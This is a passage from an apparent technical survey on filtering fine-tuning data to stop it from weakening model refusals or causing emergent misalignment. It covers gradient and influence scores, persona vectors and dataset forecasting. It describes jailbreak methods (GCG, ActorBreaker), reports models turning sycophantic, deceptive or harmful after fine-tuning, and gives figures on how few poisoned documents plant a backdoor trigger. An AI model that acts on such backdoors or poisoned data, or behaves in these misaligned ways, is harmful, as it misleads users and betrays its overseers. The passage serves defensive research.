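S has to be differentiable, which rules out the attack success rate (ASR), since each answer counts as either a success or a failure. Hu and colleagues use the first word of the model's answer to a harmful request instead:

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, which the softmax turns into a probability. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so S = 4.6 means that "I" is about 100 times as likely as "Sure". When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data, S began to fall at about the point where the ASR began to rise. Training on a single harmful example lowered S markedly, while training on a single benign one left it fairly stable.

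Since the loss on a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, the score of an example can also be written as

G(x) · ∇loss("Sure") − G(x) · ∇loss("I")

GradShield's score is almost the same as He and colleagues' gradient matching, which subtracts an example's similarity to safe answers from its similarity to harmful ones. GradShield uses one reference request instead of ten, and one token instead of ten. Because the score subtracts similarity to safe answers, a refusal in the customer's file should score low, as training on it makes the token "I" more likely.

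Hu and colleagues tested whether one harmful request is enough to score examples. They took 100 examples from each of five datasets, two benign and three harmful, and scored all 500 with each of ten harmful requests. The scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from the other nine. However, large differences between datasets can produce a high correlation even if the order within each dataset is unstable. The result is therefore stronger evidence that one request can separate openly harmful pairs from dialogue summaries than that it can rank the summaries.

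Scoring a file takes one backward pass per example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch, so Hu and colleagues had to record the intermediate values and rebuild each example's gradient separately. On one graphics processor, scoring took about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning, which adds 25% to the time of a four-epoch job. In the main tests, the attack success rate with GradShield stayed at or below 6%.

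### How far to trust the first word

GradShield also protects against harmful answers that don't begin with "Sure". Hu and colleagues rewrote every harmful answer in one training set to begin with "I" and an offer to help. GradShield reduced the ASR from 100% to 7%, with an average grade of 1.25 on the scale of 1 to 5. Training on these answers still raised the logit of "Sure" for harmful requests. The safety score depends on a single word, but the example's own gradient covers its whole answer, and the rest of a harmful answer evidently pushes the model towards compliance too.

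False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose a shop's customer-service file consists of polite replies that open with "Sure, I can help with that". Training on them could make "Sure" more likely after any request, including a harmful one, so the filter might delete much of the file. Some deletions would be justified if the replies do weaken refusals, but others might not be. For customer data, Hu and colleagues' tests used dialogue summaries, news labels, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, whose answers seldom open that way.

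The score also depends on the model that computes it. When Hu and colleagues computed it with a model they had already fine-tuned on harmful data, the filter stopped separating harmful examples from benign ones, and models trained on the examples it kept became harmful. A provider would have to choose new words for a model whose refusals begin differently, or one that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

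Finally, S measures only refusal, so it can miss an example that teaches a model to write insecure code without changing how the model begins its reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. Hu and colleagues also exclude backdoors and encoded harmful data, because a model trained on these can pass the safety test.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older and more elaborate way of estimating the effect of leaving out an example. They come from 1970s statistics, and researchers began to apply them to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled them up to language models with 52 billion weights, from a previous maximum of 300 million.

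Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Now give example x a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δθ, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

H · Δθ + ε · g(x) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g(x)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The effect on any differentiable behaviour S is −ε · ∇S · H⁻¹ · g(x). The first-order rule lacks the H⁻¹ factor. If the loss has curvature 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another, a gradient of (1, 1) moves the minimum by 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. The second weight moves further because changing it raises the loss on the rest of the data less.

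A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it. The derivation also assumes a proper minimum, which fine-tuning seldom reaches. Hu and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to avoid the Hessian. They add that influence functions, unlike their score, are not designed for safety, but S in the formula can be any differentiable score, including theirs.

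Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether such methods can find harmful training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones. For each harmful answer the model then gave, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence was one of the 20.

| Method | 20 benign examples | 60 benign examples | 230 benign examples |
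|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients, no Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| Influence function (DataInf) | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time in the last column, so two of the gradient methods did far worse than chance. Leaving out the Hessian made little difference, and the simplest method in the table is close to the first-order rule, so these results challenge GradShield as much as influence functions. GradShield may avoid the problem because its score has a safe side and it uses the model as it was before fine-tuning.

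Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that changes in the weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights equally far (0.13), but the ASR changed by 0.24 percentage points after benign fine-tuning and by 90.71 after harmful fine-tuning. This argument is weak against gradient scores, because Li and colleagues measured only how far the weights moved, and a dot product also depends on direction.

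Answer length is a more likely cause. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, which is why He and colleagues scaled their gradients to the same size. A later paper, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), found the same problem after hiding 250 harmful examples among 4,750 from Alpaca. For Llama-3-8B, 19% of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful with the plain dot product, and 45% with a method that uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradient. The paper's own method combines the activation at the end of the request with the gradient at the first token of the answer, and almost all the examples it found were harmful. The harmful training and test examples came from one collection that includes variants of the same requests, so the task may have been easier than it looks.

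Gradient scores can also mistake refusals for harmful data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. Methods are scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all cut-offs; a random ranking would score less than 0.01. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity of gradients scored 0.567, but only 0.442 once the ordinary data included safe answers to harmful requests. The dot product fell from 0.371 to 0.234, and the similarity of activations from 0.989 to 0.585. WildGuard, a text filter, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The reference set contained only unsafe examples, the same weakness as in He and colleagues' one-sided score.

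Cosine similarity may be good enough without the Hessian. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ranked examples of bad advice with and without an approximate Hessian, deleted examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained the model. Using the Hessian gave slightly better results. Their main tests used one model with 7 billion weights, but retraining is a more convincing check than counting how many labelled examples a method finds.

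### Compressing a million gradients

GradShield's experiments used about 1,000 examples at a time. A full gradient has one entry for each trained weight, so a developer who wants to screen a large collection and reuse the results can't store a full gradient for every example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients, and Reddy and colleagues simplified it into SimpleLoRIF in October 2026.

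For each linear layer, an example's gradient is the matrix product of two things that training computes anyway, the layer's inputs X and the gradients Y at its outputs, with one row per token. SimpleLoRIF never builds the full matrix:

1. It multiplies X and Y by fixed random matrices that reduce each row to 32 numbers.
2. It multiplies the results together to get a 32 × 32 matrix M. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million entries in its gradient, and M has 1,024.
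3. It approximates M by a single column times a single row, M ≈ uvᵀ, and stores only u and v, which takes 64 numbers.

The random projection distorts individual gradients, but it preserves their dot products on average. The program then compares two examples, one with factors u and v and the other with u′ and v′, by

similarity = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′), summed over the layers

This equals the dot product of the two approximate gradients, and the program never has to rebuild them. The program also scales the gradients to a common size, so long and short answers are easier to compare.

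Using only the last four transformer blocks, the stacked groups of layers in a language model, saves the most time. The backward pass starts at the output and normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, but here it can stop after four blocks. This cut the embedding time by 91.53%. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well the embeddings predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUROC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight blocks added little. These values are modest, and the best layers for mathematics may not be the best for safety.

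SimpleLoRIF also drops the Hessian. Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need accurate estimates of influence because they only need to rank examples. But H⁻¹ can change the order of the examples as well as the size of their scores. In LoRIF's tests on GPT-2 small, keeping some of the curvature improved predictions of how retrained models would behave, as measured by rank correlation. The results of Paulo and colleagues support dropping the Hessian better than the ranking argument does.

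The program used Qwen 3 0.6B, an embedding model with 0.6 billion weights, to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors.

### SafeTulu

To turn the embeddings into a filter, Reddy and colleagues clustered the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster and deleted the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples. They call the remainder SafeTulu.

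They fine-tuned models from three families on it, with three runs for each, and compared the results with those from the full dataset and from three other ways of deleting 20%. The first deleted examples at random, the second used a language model, Qwen 3 8B, to grade every example for unsafe content, and the third used He and colleagues' gradient score. They then attacked the models with GCG and ActorBreaker. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker starts a conversation with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. Each cell of the table gives the ASR for GCG and then for ActorBreaker.

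| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7%, 43.0% | 38.0%, 42.7% | 48.3%, 47.0% | 11.7%, 41.7% |
| Random deletion | 52.0%, 41.7% | 40.0%, 43.3% | 48.0%, 46.0% | 9.7%, 43.7% |
| Language-model judge | 47.3%, 39.7% | 39.0%, 41.7% | 46.3%, 45.7% | 8.7%, 43.3% |
| He and colleagues' score | 46.3%, 42.0% | 35.3%, 43.3% | 49.0%, 46.7% | 9.3%, 41.3% |
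| SafeTulu | 37.0%, 36.3% | 30.3%, 39.7% | 41.3%, 43.3% | 7.0%, 37.7% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR in all eight comparisons. Against GCG, it lowered the ASR of the three small models by 7 to 11 percentage points, well outside the variation between runs. The gains against ActorBreaker were smaller, at 3 to 7 points, and some of them could be chance, though ASR fell in every case. Gradients from one small Qwen model also helped Llama and Olmo models, which is encouraging because a developer could score a dataset once for several models. Attacks on the small models still succeeded about a third of the time or more.

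The judge is a weaker baseline than it appears. It gave whole-number grades from 0 to 5, and ties were broken at random. It deleted between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets of mathematics, code, tables and science, which is what a random draw among equally harmless examples would produce. If that is what happened, the judge singled out only about 5% of Tulu 3, and nearly three quarters of its deletions were random. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it deleted 10% of the data, with a GCG success rate of 35.0%. This is still worse than SafeTulu's 30.3%, but the difference is smaller.

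Deleting more data by gradient score also helped only up to a point. On the same model, the success rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0% with 5% of the data deleted, 33.7% with 10%, and 30.3% with 20%, but rose to 39.0% with 40%.

SafeTulu had little effect on what the models could do. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.6% on MMLU-Pro, against 29.3% with the full dataset, and 67.5% on school mathematics problems, against 68.5%. On a test of over-refusal, it refused 66.5% of harmless requests, against 68.6%, so it didn't become safer just by refusing more of everything. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 46.1% on following instructions, against 37.2% with the full dataset, but random deletion raised the score almost as much, to 45.2%. The three runs on the full dataset varied widely, so at least one probably went badly.

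### What the filter removed

The gradient filter removed 7.9% of one mathematics subset, NuminaMath, and 19.4% of another built from school problems. Reddy and colleagues compared the deleted examples with the rest. In NuminaMath, where answers include Python code and its output, error messages from failed code were 1.71 times as common among the deleted examples. In a second subset, requests to "write a Python function" were 1.74 times as common among the deleted examples, while problems that use calculus were about half as common. The filter also tended to delete story problems in which quantities carry over from one calculation to the next, and to keep problems with explicit algebra.

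Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply at once. Their results only partly support this. In a subset of coding tasks, the filter tended to delete general discussions of software design and keep answers with working code. The deleted examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 largest subsets. Reddy and colleagues call the patterns suggestive and do not claim that failed code or narrative arithmetic causes the damage. Someone could test this by deleting only the NuminaMath examples with error messages and retraining.

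The filter also deleted much of Tulu 3's own safety data: 39.4% of one safety subset and 41.0% of another, about twice the overall rate. One of the deleted examples is a bare one-sentence refusal. This looks like the confusion between refusals and harmful answers that Jiao and colleagues found, since SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers. It may also help explain why deleting 40% of the data brought no benefit. The score from He and colleagues compares examples with safe answers too, but it did worse in these tests. However, it also averages all the harmful references into one vector, whereas SimpleLoRIF keeps them in separate clusters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using safe answers. A version of SafeTulu that kept all the safety data might do better still.

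### A test on insecure code

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can connect training data to harm of a completely different kind, as in emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral Small 24B. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples.

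The insecure examples tended to be more similar to the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. When the same models were used before fine-tuning, the values were 0.552 and 0.431, close to chance or below it. A provider would therefore have to train the misaligned model before looking for the cause, so the method is useful for investigating a model but not for screening an upload.

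Even the 0.865 is hard to interpret, because both models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which alone could make the two sets of gradients differ. When Reddy and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Qwen model the harmful answers from Mistral, the AUROC dropped to 0.247, so the secure code now looked more harmful than the insecure code. When Mistral scored Qwen's answers, the AUROC was 0.832. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would show how much of the signal comes from having trained on the examples being scored.

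## Finding examples that cause broader misalignment

The filters described so far look for data that weaken refusals. Emergent misalignment is harder to screen for, because the provider has to predict a change in the model's general character from data on a single subject. In Reddy and colleagues' test on insecure code, this was possible only with a model that was already misaligned. Other methods look for a bad trait in the data, estimate each example's effect on that trait, or have a language model read the dataset and forecast how training on it will change the model.

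### Why harmful requests are a poor reference set

LARF and DataShield compare each example with answers to openly harmful requests, but the data that cause emergent misalignment may look nothing like those answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. A Python function that fails to check its inputs has little in common with reference answers about weapons and fraud.

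In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. The makers of these datasets had removed openly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged. Vetter and colleagues then asked each model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned. After training on good advice about the same subjects, the share was never above 0.42%, so the subjects weren't the cause.

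Training data don't have to be harmful to cause broader misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. When the training answers were only slightly wrong, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the most absurd training answers, the share was over 60%.

The damage spreads unevenly, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations. In all twelve settings, the trained model's answers were less evil on prompts that were farther away. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on bad examples of one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) in one subject (medicine, finance or sport), then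 tested them on every combination of task and subject. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A provider screening medical advice would therefore probably learn more from examples of bad financial advice than from bad summaries of medical articles.

### Persona vectors

Instead of harmful requests, the reference can be a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, represent traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as directions in activation space. Like DataShield's compliance direction, a trait direction comes from a contrast between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The score of a training example, called the projection difference, is

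score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the trait direction, x is the request, y is the dataset's answer, y′ is the model's own answer, and a is the activation at a chosen layer. This is DataShield's shift with a different direction. The average score gives a warning about the whole dataset, and the individual scores rank the examples.

*Persona Vectors* found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along the direction for a trait and how much of that trait the model then shows. It also used these directions to identify data that would give a model the trait. Later tests suggest that identifying data this way works less well when the only thing wrong with the data is that they are false.

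Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built two datasets for each of 12 facts, both teaching the same false version of the fact. For one dataset, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

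Trait directions did not reveal this difference. Both kinds of data scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. The scores seem to detect falsehood rather than the damage it will do. How strongly the model still represented the true fact after training was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96 with misaligned answers for the first kind of data, but a provider can't measure that before training. Trait directions also cover only the traits that someone thought to include.

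A trait score could also flag text that does no damage. Vetter and colleagues found individual features in the models' activations that control misalignment. Strengthening one of them in a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned. Of the million web documents they searched, those that activated such features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. A filter based only on activations might therefore delete a customer's crime novels unnecessarily.

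### Concept Influence

The projection difference is a shortcut for Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues. Apart from its sign, the full influence of a training example z is

∇(v · a(x_test)) · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z)

The first gradient is the change in the weights that would most increase the trait on a test prompt, and H is the Hessian. An ordinary influence function starts from the loss on one answer, so it can find training data related to that answer's incidental content. In one case, a misaligned model's answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary method traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

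Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining models. They used four datasets of political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics, each with half good and half bad examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, deleted some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained again. A judge model then scored the new models for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

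Deleting the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For example, the full code dataset gave Qwen an evil score of about 1, while its highest-ranked part gave a score roughly ten times as high. A dataset that does little harm as a whole can therefore contain a group of examples that does a lot of harm when used alone.

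Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets for Qwen, but it didn't always beat the projection difference. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data, and it did well when the training data were close in subject to the test questions. It was less reliable for evil on the mathematics data, where a simpler score, v · a(x, y), sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness because a provider most needs help when the data seem unrelated to the harm.

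Concept Influence uses test prompts paired with the fine-tuned model's answers, so the provider has to train the bad model first. It also takes about 20 times as long to compute as the simplest score.

On real data, the simplest score did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simplest score ranked safest also raised the benchmark score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8. Some of this benefit may come from training on less data, and all of these evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale.

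### Which bad examples do the most damage

Paulo and colleagues tested whether every bad example does the same damage, in which case a provider could just delete as many as possible. They used datasets that contained only bad advice, about cars, careers or education. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples at a time, then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. To rank the examples, they compared each one's gradient with the gradients of the misaligned model's own answers, giving bad answers and good answers opposite signs. The opposite signs cancel what all the answers have in common, as safe references do in the refusal filters.

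They then tried different ways of removing a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times for each. The text filter WildGuard provided a second ranking.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Fifth that WildGuard rates most harmful | about 45% |
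| Fifth that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The ranking is clearly informative, since removing the same amount of data could lower or raise misalignment depending on which examples were removed. But a fall from 45% to 40% is small for a defence. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A filter that removed nine in ten bad examples could therefore leave enough to misalign the model, at least when there is little good data to dilute them.

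Detecting bad data is a different problem from finding the most damaging examples. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard detected the bad advice with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did.

The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, which fits the results from *Knowingly Wrong*, but these properties correlated only moderately with influence. When Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate examples on such properties and chose training data by those ratings, misalignment changed less than when they chose data by influence scores. Length and training loss predicted influence little.

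The rankings also didn't carry over well between models. Scores from Qwen or Llama models were generally less useful for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings. The gradients behind SafeTulu worked across model families, so transfer may be easier for examples that weaken refusals than for those that cause emergent misalignment. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways.

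### Cleaning a dataset by forecast

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting* (not the team behind *SPARD*), avoid training the bad model by having a language model read the data. Their forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy. It combines four numbers:

- how often that failure appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs;
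- how consistently the dataset pushes towards the failure, in the language model's judgement;
- the dataset's strongest push towards any of the failures;
- how often the model already fails in this way.

A logistic regression fitted to earlier runs turns these into a probability. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801 on new datasets and stronger models. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read a sample of the data and guessed.

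The same forecasts can guide a filter, which repeats these steps:

1. The program summarises the behaviour in the current dataset.
2. It forecasts each failure and explains which patterns in the data are responsible.
3. It stops if no forecast exceeds the level expected for harmless data.
4. Otherwise, a classifier reads each example alongside the forecast and deletes those that show a predicted failure.

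The forecast helps the classifier find problematic examples. One test mixed harmless answers with sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor coding answers. The classifier found 2% of the poor coding answers without the forecast and still only 21% with it.

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning dataset. The conversations had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, but the researchers' method deleted 244 of them. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the share of misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 15 failures.

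| Model | No filter | Forecast filter | 244 random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The filter lowered misalignment on three models, but random deletion worked better for GPT-4.1. Most of the differences are tiny. Deleting random conversations doubled the measured misalignment of Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on which examples happen to remain.

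Filtering showed no clear benefit in longer conversations. A model acting as auditor talked to versions of GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, and a judge graded how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. UltraChat may contain too little harmful data for filtering to help much. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the conversations with sycophantic advice, the filter cut misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron.

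### When there are no bad examples to remove

All of these filters assume that some examples are worse than others and that deleting them will help. Askin and colleagues found a case where this fails. They studied distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself, and the teacher only supplies the probability that it would have given each token. Training minimises

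average over the student's answers of Σ [log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)]

where π is the probability that each model gives the token. The teacher had become misaligned through fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data. The student started out aligned, and the 240 prompts were harmless. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and the program discarded any answer that did not score above 60 on both before it could affect the weights. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers.

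The filter made almost no difference. 39.6% of the Llama student's test answers were misaligned with the filter and 39.3% without it. The figures were 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

The teacher shifts the student's whole distribution of answers, including the harmless ones. Suppose the student might write either "may" or "will" in ordinary advice, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Training makes "will" more likely, and a filter would not be expected to reject either answer. Thousands of such changes could make the student more like the teacher even if none of the sentences are harmful.

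Askin and colleagues separated the two influences by changing the text while keeping the same teacher. They used a form of distillation that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. After a Llama student was trained on correct solutions to mathematics problems with a misaligned teacher's probabilities, 21.8% of its test answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the original model. With an aligned teacher, training even on text that had earlier misaligned the student lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 3.3%.

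A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads text rather than a teacher's probabilities, so the on-policy result doesn't apply directly. But Askin and colleagues also ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on misaligned teachers' answers that had passed the same filter. Between 26% and 30% of the students' test answers were still misaligned. The filter may have helped, since the teachers were more misaligned than the students, but training on answers that each looked safe still transferred much of the misalignment.

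Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, can have a similar problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used activations to rank examples by how closely they matched a rise in sycophancy, but deleting the top 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. Xiao and Aranguri had used the same kind of ranking on a model's tendency to comply when a prompt contained a distraction, and deleting 30,000 examples reduced that tendency by 63%. So the method can work when a limited group of examples causes the fault, but sycophancy seems to have come from small effects spread across the data.

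A filter that judges one example at a time can't reliably detect such effects. Suppose that the examples in a bad dataset score only 0.05 standard deviations higher, on average, than those in a good one. The AUROC for telling single examples apart would be about 0.51, barely better than chance. But the average score of 5,000 examples from the bad dataset would be about 3.5 standard errors above the good dataset's average, which is easy to detect. This may be why *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict the effects of a whole dataset and leaves the search for individual bad examples to later work.

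A provider may know that a file is dangerous without knowing which examples to delete. It can then refuse the file, find out which model wrote the answers, or fine-tune a model on it and test that model carefully. General test questions may not be enough. *Conditional misalignment* found that a model trained on a mix of bad and good data can seem fine until a prompt contains cues from its training. A filter that misses some of the bad examples also leaves a mix, so the tests should include prompts that resemble the customer's data.

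## Setting the cut-off, and rewriting instead of deleting

A score ranks a file's examples by risk, but the provider still has to decide how many to delete, and a bad cut-off can undo the benefit of a good score. The provider can also keep a flagged example and rewrite its answer, which makes the filter's mistakes less damaging.

### Four ways to choose a cut-off

One way to set the threshold is to label a small sample and pick the value that best separates harmful from harmless examples, as SAFT does with 100 examples. If ten of the 100 are harmful and the threshold catches nine, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. The threshold also may not suit the next customer's file. The GradShield paper argues that files differ too much for one fixed threshold and that a provider can't label a fresh sample for every customer. The Bayesian Data Scheduler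 paper adds that scores can fall anywhere in a wide range, which makes a good threshold hard to find.

Deleting a fixed percentage of the data requires no labels, and the customer knows in advance how much will be deleted. Shen and colleagues use this rule in SEAL. However, the right percentage depends on λ, which is unknown. If a provider always deletes 20% and only 1% of the file is harmful, at least 19 of every 20 deleted examples are good. If 30% is harmful, even a perfect ranking leaves one harmful example in every eight that remain.

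A program can also estimate the cut-off from the scores alone, without labels or a guess at λ. If harmful and benign examples form two humps in a histogram of the scores, it can fit a bell curve to each and cut between them. But two equally large groups with the same spread merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Even when there are two clear humps, the groups may differ in topic rather than harm.

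The last rule is to search for the cut-off. The program deletes some examples, trains a model on the rest, tests it, and moves the cut-off if the result is bad. This measures the behaviour of the finished model, which is what the provider cares about, but each attempt requires a training run, and the search can't account for harm that the test misses.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly removes 5% of benign ones.

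| Examples in the file | Harmful | Harmful ones left | Benign ones lost | Harmful share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | about 50 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4,950 | 0.1% |

In the first file, two thirds of the deleted examples are harmful, but in the second only about 15% are.

Real filters can be much worse than this. In Choi and colleagues' test at λ = 0.3, SAFT with one singular vector caught 59% of the harmful examples and removed about 22% of the benign ones. At those rates, a file of 1,000 examples, ten of them harmful, would lose about 213 benign examples and keep about four harmful ones.

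The second and third files end up with the same share of harmful examples, but one has a single harmful example left and the other has 100. The two files are equally safe if the damage depends on the share, but the larger one is far more dangerous if it depends on the number.

### Number or share?

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, comes from backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. They added documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training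 text.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate (ASR) depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted the formula

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^β))

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset 100 times as large needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the exact figure is uncertain. But their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo point the same way. A backdoor that switched the model's answers into German took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the file had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

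Backdoors are a special case because ordinary examples never contain the trigger and so do little to weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a fixed number of harmful examples is also enough to break down a model's refusals in general. A similar effect seems plausible, since ordinary task data seldom contain harmful requests either. It would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that safety got worse when they enlarged a file and kept its harmful share at 20%.

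If the number of harmful examples left after filtering is what matters, large files need better filters. To leave only ten, a filter has to catch 90% of 100 harmful examples, but 99% of 1,000.

The number of harmful examples needed to do damage depends on how the model is trained, though. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in the German test with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers, the opposite of the backdoor behaviour, brought the ASR below 30%. A provider with an imperfect filter could therefore also lower the learning rate or add examples of the right behaviour.

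### GradShield's search

GradShield combines fitted curves with a search:

1. The program fine-tunes the model on the whole file and tests its safety. If the model passes, the provider releases it without filtering anything.
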